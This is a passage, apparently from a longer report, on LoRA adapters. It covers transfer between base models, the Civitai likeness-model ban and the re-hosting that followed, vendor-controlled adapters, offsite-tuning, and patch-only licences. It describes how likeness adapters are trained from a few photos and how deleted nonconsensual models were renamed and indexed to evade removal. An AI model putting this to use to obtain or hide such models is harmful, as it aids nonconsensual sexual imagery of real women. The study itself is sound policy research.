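Moving an adapter between less similar models requires some form of translation. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an image adapter during training to the dominant directions of its base's own matrices. It then matches corresponding parts of the two models and projects the adapter onto the new one. Transferred adapters for two visual styles scored about as well as adapters trained directly on the new model. The method can't convert the ordinary adapters people have already published, because they don't meet the restriction. The 2025 work on Stable Diffusion XL removed this requirement, also for image models.

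For language models, *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) converts adapters between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by matching the strongest directions in the source and target bases' matrices. This takes 20 minutes on one graphics card and needs no training data. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 0.85%, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the target. However, the 16 results in its main comparison average about 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones, so conversion seems to preserve only about half of the gain. Thirteen of the 16 changes were smaller than half a percent, and two results on one science test account for most of the improvement. This is weak evidence that an adapter can be moved between model families without retraining.

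Retraining gives clearer results. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses the old model and its adapter as a teacher. The new model writes practice questions from five examples, a filter keeps those that resemble the original training data, and a new adapter learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 43.3% with its adapters, and Gemma 7B averaged 37.8% without any. After the transfer, Gemma reached 45.4% with the better of two filters. On 57 knowledge tests, where Gemma was already far ahead of its teacher, it gained less than a percentage point. Each transfer took about ten hours on one data-centre chip.

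Researchers have continued to look for methods that need fewer resources. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) records how fine-tuning alters the old model's activations, rather than moving the weight changes themselves. It then constructs an update that has a similar effect in the new model, even if that model has a different number of layers. *DART* (2026), which converts adapters for fast video generators, gives a reason to measure effects this way. A converted adapter can keep its rank and overall strength but lose the look it gave the video. *GRAFT* (2026) uses an old adapter only as the starting point for further training on a new model, with new examples of the task.

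Most of these methods require the original base. *Cross-LoRA* uses its weights to match corresponding directions, Rinaldi and colleagues' method uses its activations, and *Trans-LoRA* requires running the teacher model to generate answers. Someone who has only the adapter cannot do any of this, so keeping the base private prevents conversion much more effectively than it prevents adding the adapter directly to a closely related model.

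The teaching approach can still work without the base weights if the owner sells access to the base with the adapter loaded. A teacher only has to supply answers, so a customer could in principle train a different model on them. Alpaca and Vicuna both learned from the answers of OpenAI models, without access to those models' weights. The owner can forbid this in the terms of service and watch for suspicious use, but withholding the weights does not prevent it.

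## Image-model adapters on a public base

Keeping a base model private stops most outsiders from using its adapters, but the base of an image generator is usually public, and the dispute is about the adapters. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion or the newer Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Many adapters for these models add a drawing style or a fictional character. Thousands of others reproduce the likeness of a real person, usually with no sign that the person agreed, and some people use these adapters to make sexual images.

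### How an adapter learns a face or a style

These generators start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. During training, the model estimates the noise that was added to a picture. A program then compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve the next estimate.

Training a LoRA repeats the process with a small set of new pictures, but changes only the adapter's weights. Suppose the pictures show one actor in different clothes, rooms and lighting, and every caption contains the same made-up word. Learning to draw the actor's face reduces the error on every picture, whereas learning to draw a particular sofa helps with only one. The adapter therefore mainly learns the face, and including the made-up word, called a trigger, in a later prompt makes the model draw it. To teach a style,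 the trainer instead uses one artist's pictures of many subjects, which have the line or brushwork in common.

The base model can already draw people, rooms and light, so the adapter needs few examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found from creators' posted descriptions that some popular likeness adapters used about 200 pictures, but many used as few as 20. Training takes a graphics card with about 24 GB of memory, which high-end gaming cards have. The paper's training time of 15 minutes comes from a YouTube tutorial rather than a measurement, but even several hours would deter few people.

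Users can also add several adapters to one base, for example one for a person's likeness and one for watercolour painting. This makes it hard to judge a file by itself. A likeness adapter trained only on ordinary portraits can still produce sexual images if somebody combines it with another adapter.

### How Civitai distributes the files

Civitai, the largest site for sharing such adapters, opened in November 2022. Each adapter's page shows sample images and tags, and usually lists its trigger words and base model. Users can download the file and run it on their own computers, or generate images on Civitai's service by paying in Buzz, a site currency that costs $1 per 1,000 Buzz.

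They can also train adapters there. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained per month, from a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power. A supplier's case study is partly advertising, but moderators couldn't examine even a tenth of that many by hand.

In 2023 Civitai let users offer Buzz as a "bounty" for the best adapter of a chosen subject. Many of the early bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. The technology news site 404 Media also found one for a private person with no significant online presence (*Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*). The sums were mostly small. Adapters and other models tagged "Celebrity" had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether when Hawkins and colleagues counted, so most of their makers were probably not motivated by tips.

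Civitai has more control over images made through its service than over downloads. OctoML, a company that generated images for Civitai, at one point put a filter on everything it produced, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. A Civitai community manager complained that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too. It did not affect people who ran downloaded adapters on their own computers.

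### The Oxford count of likeness models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute made the most careful count of these files before Civitai banned them. They used Civitai's API to list every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that nearly all of these were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRAs.

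Downloads were spread across many models, with the 100 most popular accounting for about 1.4 million, or a tenth of the total. Ninety-seven of these models depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the subjects were actors or musicians, but 14 models depicted adult film performers and 13 depicted internet personalities. Elsewhere in the data, the researchers found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

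Uploads were more concentrated. One user had posted 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one.

The researchers then examined 15,349 models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, on both Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out those that hardly anyone had downloaded and judged from names and descriptions whether each was meant to depict a real person:

| Base | Likeness models on Hugging Face | Likeness models on Civitai |
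|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of the likeness models depicted women. Likeness models made up a growing share of new Flux adapters on Civitai through the autumn of 2024, reaching 44% in December. Flux drew better pictures than earlier open models, and the number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped in the month it came out. The better public base thus led people to make new deltas, even though the old ones still worked on the old base.

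These figures count files and downloads, not abusive images. Someone may download a model several times without using it, or make thousands of pictures from a single download. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they could not say how many of the models produced convincing or sexual ones. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had "nude", but creators had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The data also exclude adapters that people train at home and never post.

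The comparison between the two sites is also rough. Hugging Face reports downloads for the past month and Civitai for a model's lifetime, so the researchers had to use different cut-offs to exclude unpopular files. The Civitai half of the table includes only LoRAs.

### Payment companies and Civitai's ban

At the time of the count, Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its pages more clearly than the adapters. A creator could post a model of an actress as long as the sample images were not suggestive. Civitai made the rules much stricter in spring 2025, mainly because it needed companies to process its payments.

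On 23 April, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to payment processors. The changes did not satisfy the company that handled Civitai's card payments. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, Civitai soon announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, preventing users from buying Buzz or starting memberships.

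The day before the pause began, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, regardless of content. The ban included fan art that showed a character with the actor's likeness, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law against nonconsensual intimate images. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return.

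404 Media (2025) reported in July that many creators had moved their models from Civitai to Tensor.Art, a similar site. That month Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted adult and celebrity models, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The maker of a public base also has some influence over how it is used. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content. In response, Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). But Stability AI could not switch off the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

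Civitai eventually separated the content that card companies would accept from the rest. In April 2026 it made its main address a safe-for-work site and moved mature content to another site, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in its advertisement *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) that the second site takes only cryptocurrency. Payment companies had great influence over Civitai while it depended on cards, but a site that takes only cryptocurrency has less reason to follow their rules.

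### What happened to the removed adapters

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the files, and volunteers used that time to copy them. By July 2025, more than 5,000 of the likeness models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the known copies were roughly a tenth of the total. The reporter found them using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had studied 230,000 Civitai models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

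The copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users found them through a separate index, which matched a model's old name or address to the file's new location. The division of labour resembled that on MangaHelpers, where one person supplied a raw and another the translation, except that here one site stored the files and another identified them.

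It was unclear whether Hugging Face's rules allowed the copies. Hawkins and colleagues thought likeness models probably broke a rule against publishing content that represents people without their consent. 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly forbade them, and Hugging Face did not answer its questions.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a larger study, searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual content or copyrighted characters. By the end of May 2026 it had found 23,947, of which 22,806 were LoRAs. The total counts copies on different sites separately, and about 41% of it consists of copies that one site made from another.

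One of the eight sites is an archive that collects models from the others and publishes no content rules. About half of the April 2025 models in the whole dataset reached the archive on one day, 24 April, just after Civitai first tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it looks more like a bulk copy than thousands of creators each deciding to move, because the jump was so sudden and creators kept posting such models to Civitai at nearly the same rate. The researchers found 8,318 models on the archive, 997 of which had already disappeared from Civitai.

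Only 935 models in the study depicted real people, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted before the ban. The actual decline may be smaller than the 97% these counts imply, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and classified models by their descriptions, so they would have missed a copy called "Test model". Still, searching a large site for a celebrity's name probably turns up far fewer adapters now than in 2024.

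*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, since updated) reports that a May 2026 search found over 29,000 suspect models on Civitai and Hugging Face. The search terms included words as common as "realistic", so the figure must include many harmless models and is weak evidence of how well the ban worked.

### New laws and enforcement

The Take It Down Act, which took effect in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. The Act does not seem to cover adapters directly, because an adapter is not an image, but Civitai gave the Act as a reason for its ban.

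Britain has gone further by creating an offence aimed at the tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence, in the section *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The official text marks the section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force when that version appeared.

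A second offence covers tools that generate fake intimate images of a person. The definition includes "information in electronic form", according to *Online Safety* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. That phrase is broad enough to include an adapter file.

Both offences depend on what someone made or adapted the generator to do. They would cover an adapter trained for the prohibited purpose, but presumably not a general base such as Flux. A plain likeness adapter is harder to classify because the same file can make a birthday card or a sexual image, so prosecutors would probably need other evidence of its purpose. The child-abuse offence also covers possession, so it applies to copies on home computers, which hosts cannot delete.

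After Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), raised concerns about the models on Hugging Face, the company changed its terms in November 2025. Account holders now have to take steps to reduce the risks of what they upload, especially the risk that people will use it to make child sexual exploitation material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing appropriate about it, eSafety can take action against the company. Adapters can also weaken the safeguards of language models, which raises a related problem for hosts.

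### Whether removing adapters works

One view is that removing adapters from the host greatly reduces casual misuse. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to make it significantly harder, "at least temporarily", to create nonconsensual AI pornography. Before the ban, a person with no technical skill could search for a name, look at the samples and click a button. Afterwards, that person had to know that an archive existed, find a working copy and often install software to run it. Many people acting on impulse will presumably give up.

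Strict enforcement also seems to have worked for some files. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. The site already prohibited such models and actively looked for them, and it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. A few users post many of the files, so closing their accounts could remove a large share of the supply. The archive's copies on Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts.

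The opposing view is that small files for a public base are too easy to copy or remake. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people request sexual fakes. Over 41 days in early 2026, the study collected links to 1,451 adult AI models, nearly all on one archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted by at least one original host, yet people could still download them. The paper concludes that hosts should focus on preventing publication, because deletion comes too late.

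The 63% figure shows that many of the surviving models had outlived a deletion, but not what share of deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only working links and so missed any model that had vanished everywhere. Comparing the 5,000 copies with the 50,000 deletions gives a better idea of that share, and suggests that volunteers had not restored most of the files to Hugging Face within two months. But they may have copied the most popular files first, in which case a tenth of the files could meet much more than a tenth of the demand.

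Evidence about the images themselves is discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and a major deepfake site closed a week later. They estimated how much deepfake posting there would have been without these events, using posting in other pornographic categories. Deepfake activity did not fall on any of the forums, and in several respects it rose.

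The study's data run to the end of September 2025 and so include the months after Civitai's ban. If the ban had cut off the forums' supply of images, a drop should have been visible. But people who post on such forums are committed users, the group least likely to give up when an adapter is hard to find, so the study provides little evidence about casual users. It also ended before the Act's May 2026 deadline for platforms to set up a removal process.

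Hosts could make copying harder by sharing the hashes of removed files, as Wang and colleagues propose. The archive's index already uses Civitai's hashes to help people find copies, and Hugging Face could use the same hashes to block them. This would stop exact copies with little effort, but not new adapters trained on the same 20 photographs or copies on sites that refuse to take part.

Removing likeness adapters is also becoming less relevant to the people with the least protection. In the 4chan data, 56% of the fakes depicted people who were not celebrities. Makers often needed only one photograph, which a public image or video model could alter without an adapter for that person. Likeness adapters still mattered for celebrities, and almost all of the adapters on the board depicted women. Removing them therefore helps a well-known actress more than a student whose classmate has one picture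 of her. General models that can undress or animate anyone are the greater danger to the student. Some of these are adapters, which hosts could remove without having to recognize anyone's face.

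## Adapters for base models the vendor keeps

Civitai and Hugging Face can delete an adapter, but they cannot stop people from running Stable Diffusion. Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, have let outside developers customize models while controlling where the customized versions run. Apple kept this control even though it gave developers a copy of the base model. OpenAI's customers receive neither the base nor the delta.

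### Apple's adapter toolkit

Apple builds a language model into its phones, tablets and computers, and app developers use it through the Foundation Models framework. For version 26 of its operating systems, Apple published a toolkit for training LoRA adapters. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, members of its developer programme can download the toolkit once they accept the terms.

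The toolkit contains training scripts and "model assets" for one version of the system model. These assets must include the base weights in some form, because developers can load the model and generate text on a Mac with 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a GPU. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. The finished adapter is about 160 MB, roughly 19 times the size of the Llama 2 adapter in PyTorch's tutorial.

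Developers can train and test an adapter without further permission, but they have to request an "entitlement" from Apple to put one in an app for customers. Apple mentions no separate review of each adapter. It tells developers not to alter the program that packages adapters, because the resulting file has to meet the operating system's requirements.

Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so the developer has to train one for every version the app's customers have. Apple recommends keeping the adapters on a server so that each device downloads only the one it can use. Apple changed the model between two test releases of the toolkit, and developers reported that newer test versions of the operating system rejected their old adapters.

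Version 26.0.0 was the last release of Apple's adapter training toolkit. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a developer whose apps used custom adapters asked whether there would be a toolkit for the next operating systems. Someone replied, "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." That person presumably works for Apple, since they also promised to update the toolkit's page, which now carries the same news.

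Developers who kept the toolkit still have the base weights and their adapters, and can combine the two on a Linux machine. But their customers' phones won't load the adapters after updating to version 27. Apple controlled what customers ran through the software on their phones, so it could give developers the base weights without losing that control.

Apple now lets developers use other models instead. Apple's *Resources* describes Core AI, a set of tools for running a developer's own models on Apple devices, and the Foundation Models framework now accepts language models from other providers. A developer who ships a complete model doesn't have to retrain it whenever Apple changes its own, but customers have to download far more than 160 MB.

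### Phi Silica and Gemini Nano

Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, a small language model that runs on Copilot+ Windows PCs. Developers can train an adapter for it without the base weights. According to Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, they prepare two files of example conversations, train the adapter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which typically takes 45 to 60 minutes, and then download it.

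An app loads the adapter by giving Windows the file's location. Microsoft describes no approval process for individual adapters, but it controls the function that loads them and still labels that function experimental. Microsoft also classes Phi Silica's functions as a "Limited Access Feature", so developers need special authorization or a token to use them. The model's features are unavailable in China.

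Microsoft (2025) described an adapter that writes multiple-choice questions for Kahoot!, a classroom quiz platform. Microsoft trained it on 10,000 of about 13,000 example questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from teaching materials. The adapter has only about 1% as many weights as the model. It cut the share of questions that broke the app's rules, such as length limits, by 75%. Microsoft also reported a "4.6X uplift" when people compared 2,350 pairs of questions. A panel of AI judges found a smaller difference, preferring the adapted model in 22.5% of cases and the unadapted one in 14.5%.

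Developers select a version of Phi Silica before training an adapter, and Microsoft tells them to pick the latest. Its guide doesn't cover what happens to an existing adapter when Windows replaces the model. Since an adapter normally works with only one base model, the developer would probably have to retrain it.

Google controls the adapters for Gemini Nano, the model on many Android phones. Google's *Gemini Nano* shows LoRA adapters inside AICore, the part of Android that stores and updates the model. App developers can send the model instructions or use ready-made functions such as summarizing and proofreading, but Google describes no way for them to add an adapter. In *LoRA in AI Core*, a developer with a Pixel 9 saw the adapters in Google's diagram, found no function for loading one, and asked how to do it.

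Google trains these adapters itself. When it releases a new version of Gemini Nano, it tests each feature in every supported language and decides whether the feature needs a new adapter, according to Google (2025). App developers avoid the retraining that Apple required, but they can't train the model for a task that Google hasn't chosen.

Developers can instead supply a whole model. John O'Reilly, for example, wanted an Android app to analyse golf swings without sending anything to a server, so he fine-tuned Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to imitate the larger Gemini on this one task. Google can replace Gemini Nano without affecting his app.

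Phi Silica and Gemini Nano run on customers' machines, so the weights must be stored there. A vendor can encrypt the files, but the device must decrypt them to run the model, and a skilled owner may be able to copy them at that point. Anyone with a copy could study an adapter or run it on other hardware, but the copy wouldn't make other people's phones accept the adapter.

### Fine-tuning on OpenAI's servers

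OpenAI keeps both the base model and the fine-tuned model. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains the model on its own servers, and the customer sends questions to the tuned model over the internet. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists commands to create, pause, resume, cancel and inspect training jobs, but none to download weights. Customers don't need to know whether OpenAI stores the result as an adapter or a full copy.

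Customers also have nothing to take elsewhere when OpenAI withdraws its fine-tuning service, which it is now doing. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that organizations new to fine-tuning could no longer start jobs. Active existing customers can start them until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

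OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026 and recommended GPT-5 nano as the replacement. A customer complained that OpenAI offered no fine-tuning for GPT-5 nano. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, another customer described using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters, because written instructions alone didn't produce a consistent personality. When OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, this customer will keep the training examples but lose the fine-tuned model.

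### Downloadable adapters from Tinker

Thinking Machines also trains models on its own servers, through a service called Tinker, but lets customers keep the adapters. The customer's program, which can run on an ordinary computer, selects the examples and sets the scoring method for the model's answers, while Tinker does the heavy calculation and updates the adapter. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service offers only LoRA, and customers can download the trained weights and use them with another company.

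The adapters are useful elsewhere because their base models are public. Thinking Machines describes Tinker as a service for open-weight models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters. These include models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Thinking Machines' own base model, Inkling, is public too. The company put the full weights on Hugging Face when it released the model in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It also previewed a smaller version but held back those weights until it had finished testing. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Inkling has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and that Thinking Machines presents it as a base for customization rather than the strongest model available. A company that earns money from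 training has less reason to keep its base model secret than one that sells the model's answers.

Tinker retires bases as well. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* promises to try to give notice and recommend a replacement. A customer who has downloaded the adapter can keep using it with a public copy of the old base. A base with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, so most customers would have to rent machines to run it, but they could choose the provider.

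A tuned public base may perform as well as a model the vendor keeps. Thinking Machines reports that the investment firm Bridgewater trained the open-weight Qwen3-235B to pick out relevant financial information. The tuned model was right 84.7% of the time on documents it hadn't seen, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Thinking Machines chose this example to advertise its service, and fine-tuning tends to help most on narrow tasks like these.

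### How offsite-tuning works

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes a way for customers to adapt a vendor's model when they cannot send the vendor their data and the vendor won't send them the model. The vendor sends a compressed stand-in for its model, the customer trains part of it, and the vendor puts the trained part into the full model.

OPT-1.3B, one of the models tested, has 24 layers. The first two and the last two serve as the adapter, so in this method the adapter is about a sixth of the base's own weights rather than a small set of extra ones. The vendor keeps eight of the 20 layers in between, at roughly equal intervals (layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22), and drops the rest. It can then train those eight to produce nearly the same output as the original 20, a process called distillation.

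The customer receives all 12 layers but trains only the four in the adapter. To find out how to change a weight, a training program measures the error in the model's answer and works backwards through the layers, so it has to go through the middle of the model to reach the first two. The eight compressed layers roughly approximate the behavior of the full middle, which is enough to push the adapter's weights in about the right direction.

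The customer then sends the four trained layers back, and the vendor places them around its original 20. The customer can therefore adapt the model without showing the vendor its training data or receiving the whole model.

Xiao and colleagues tested four language models on eight sets of questions. Averaging their results gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Full model, untuned | Stand-in, tuned by the customer | Full model with the returned adapter | Full model, tuned directly |
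|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | not tested |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | not tested |

The returned adapter improved OPT-1.3B by 6.5 points, compared with 7.4 for direct fine-tuning. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to fine-tune the two largest models directly, so it is unclear how much performance those models lost by comparison. Training on the stand-in also took fewer computing resources. When the customer trained a LoRA on the adapter layers instead of updating them fully, training was up to 6.5 times faster and used as little as a fifth of the memory.

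### What the stand-in gives away

A stand-in has to resemble the full model closely enough to train a good adapter, yet be too weak to replace it. For the two smaller language models, the stand-in was arguably too strong. The tuned stand-in for OPT-1.3B scored 4.1 points higher than the untuned full model and only 2.4 points lower than the full model with the tuned adapter, so a customer could keep using the stand-in and never return the adapter.

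With image models, the tuned stand-in did almost as well as the full model with the returned adapter. For EVA, a model with a billion weights, the stand-in identified pets with 96.2% accuracy and the full model reached 96.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggested that these tests were too easy to show a difference between large and small models.

The stand-in also contains parts of the base model. The researchers skipped distillation for OPT-6.7B, so the stand-in's 18 middle layers were exact copies. Including the adapter's original four, a customer would have received 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. If the vendor later sent a stand-in with a different selection of layers, customers could compare the two and recover some of the missing layers.

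Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown the method to be free of leaks, and left open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the stand-in and the adapter. All their test models were already public, so the experiments put no private weights at risk.

### Later versions of offsite-tuning

Later researchers tried to make the stand-in worse at answering questions without making it worse for training. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each layer matters by trying many combinations, then replaces the less important layers with small substitute networks and compresses some of the matrices in the others. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) aims for compression that raises the stand-in's error but barely alters the direction in which training pushes the adapter. Unlike ScaleOT, it doesn't require the vendor to train anything first.

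ScaleOT and GradOT both worked well on OPT-1.3B. The full model scored 49.9 with ScaleOT's adapter and 49.8 with GradOT's, about the same as with direct fine-tuning. GradOT's tuned stand-in trailed the adapted full model by 4.8 points, twice the gap in the original method. But at 45.0 it still beat the untuned full model, so it would be useful to a customer who cared only about these tasks.

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for the original method. On Llama 2 7B, with half of the model compressed away, the method raised the average score on four sets of questions from 46.0% to 47.0%, whereas direct fine-tuning raised it to 65.9%. On four language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the average rose from 54.9% to 55.4%, compared with 88.6% for direct fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues were promoting a competing method and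 may not have got the best possible results from this one, but the gap is very large.

Their own method lets several customers improve one model without pooling their data. The vendor removes half of the layers and sends the rest to each customer, who trains all of them instead of just four. The vendor then combines the customers' changes and puts the trained layers back in their original places. This raised the scores to 59.4% on questions and 80.4% on language understanding.

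The better training also produced a better stand-in. On the language-understanding tasks, the tuned stand-in scored 86.0%, higher than the full model the vendor assembled from it. Fan and colleagues argue that the vendor's property is reasonably safe because the stand-in is weak when it leaves the vendor, averaging 37.3% over all the tasks against 50.5% for the original. But customers have the trained version, which averaged 64.3%. Fan and colleagues claim only to reduce the vendor's exposure and offer no formal guarantee.

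Hiding an adapter can be as hard as hiding a base model. *VeilTune* (2026) examined protocols for training a private adapter for a public model on another party's data without showing that party the adapter. The protocols reveal some intermediate values, which the data's owner could use to build a copy of the adapter. On the hardest of four tasks, the copies gave the same answer as the real adapter for 83% to 93% of the inputs, compared with at most 72% for a local model. The attack didn't contradict the protocols' security proofs, which allowed those values to be revealed.

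### A hospital's adapter for a closed model

Suppose a hospital wants a closed model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened during a stay. Xiao and colleagues suggested offsite-tuning for hospitals because hospitals cannot share patient records. The vendor sends a stand-in for the model, the hospital trains a LoRA on it, and the vendor loads the LoRA into version 4 of the model. The hospital then publishes only the LoRA for others to use, because the layers it modifies belong to the vendor's base model.

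Anyone can download the adapter, but only the vendor can run it with the full model. A second hospital has to ask the vendor to load it, and the vendor can charge for this or refuse. The hospital also has to send the vendor its patients' notes whenever it wants a summary. Offsite-tuning keeps training records private, but Xiao and colleagues left privacy during later use to other methods. If the second hospital also has the stand-in, it can run the adapter on its own machines, probably with worse results.

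Outsiders can inspect the adapter's weights, but without the base they would have trouble finding a hidden fault. If the vendor sells them access, they can test the finished model's answers, but they might miss a mistake that occurs only with unusual notes. The hospital that made the adapter has only seen it work on the stand-in, so it too has to test the finished model through the vendor.

The adapter may also have memorized details about patients. Microsoft warns that poorly fine-tuned models can repeat their training data, and makes developers responsible for removing personal information first. Someone with access to the adapted model could try to extract these details. The vendor's control would help in that case, because the vendor could stop loading the adapter even though the hospital could not recall the copies it had published.

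When the vendor retires version 4, the adapter file still works, but only on the old stand-in. If the vendor provides a stand-in for version 5, the first hospital can train the adapter again. The computing might take only an hour, as it does for Phi Silica, but the hospital needs to have kept suitable records, and doctors have to check the new summaries. The second hospital only downloaded the adapter and has no training set, so it has to wait for both the vendor and the first hospital. The vendor could try the old adapter on the new version, though this tends to work only between closely related models. If the vendor stops supporting customization, as Apple has, both hospitals need a different model.

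They could avoid much of this by starting with a public base. Lightning Rod Labs, a Tinker customer, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to predict from clinical notes whether patients would later need treatments such as dialysis or a ventilator. On 500 questions about past cases, the model's prediction error fell by 27%, to about the level of GPT-5. Thinking Machines cautions that this doesn't show how the model would perform in clinical use.

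If the base model were public, the second hospital could run the adapter on its own machines, examine it fully and use it for as long as it liked. Anyone who wanted to search the adapter for traces of patients' records could do the same, and no vendor could stop them by cutting off access.

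## How licences and AI laws treat a delta

A hospital that runs a public base model on its own machines doesn't need the vendor's help, but it still has to follow the model's licence. AI laws may also impose duties on whoever changed the model. Programmers had rules for publishing changes separately from an original long before anyone fine-tuned a language model.

### Patch-only software licences

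An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share a program's source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. Clause 4 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lets a licence forbid people from distributing modified source code, as long as they may distribute the original together with "patch files" that make the changes when a user builds the program. The licence must still let people distribute the program built from the modified code, though it may require a different name or version number.

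The Open Source Initiative explains that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software, and authors have a right to protect their reputations. If the original stays intact and the changes are in separate files, anyone can see who wrote what. The clause comes from guidelines that the makers of Debian, a volunteer-built version of Linux, announced in 1997. According to a message in the mailing-list discussion *Integrity of source code?*, they called it a compromise and encouraged authors not to restrict modification at all. Bruce Perens, who helped write the guidelines, recalled that some authors feared other people's bad changes would pass for their own work. Few licences seem to have used the clause. In the same discussion, Cowan (2009) named one, the Q Public License, which covered older versions of the programming library Qt.

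Daniel J. Bernstein set similar terms for qmail, a mail-server program. As he explained in *qmail license*, anyone could distribute exact copies, which he identified by their checksums. Anyone distributing a modified version had to let him review the exact package first. He wanted qmail to work the same way on every machine and considered any variation a bug.

Bernstein thought patches needed no approval. American law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the changes needed to use it, so a user who applies a patch doesn't infringe copyright. He concluded that giving the user a patch can't infringe either, and cited the Game Genie decision. In *Re: Is this a free license?* (2002), a participant on a Debian mailing list argued that a distributor could even supply the original, the patches and a script to compile them, because this was "not distribution of a modified version". Users who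 ran the script would have the modified program within minutes.

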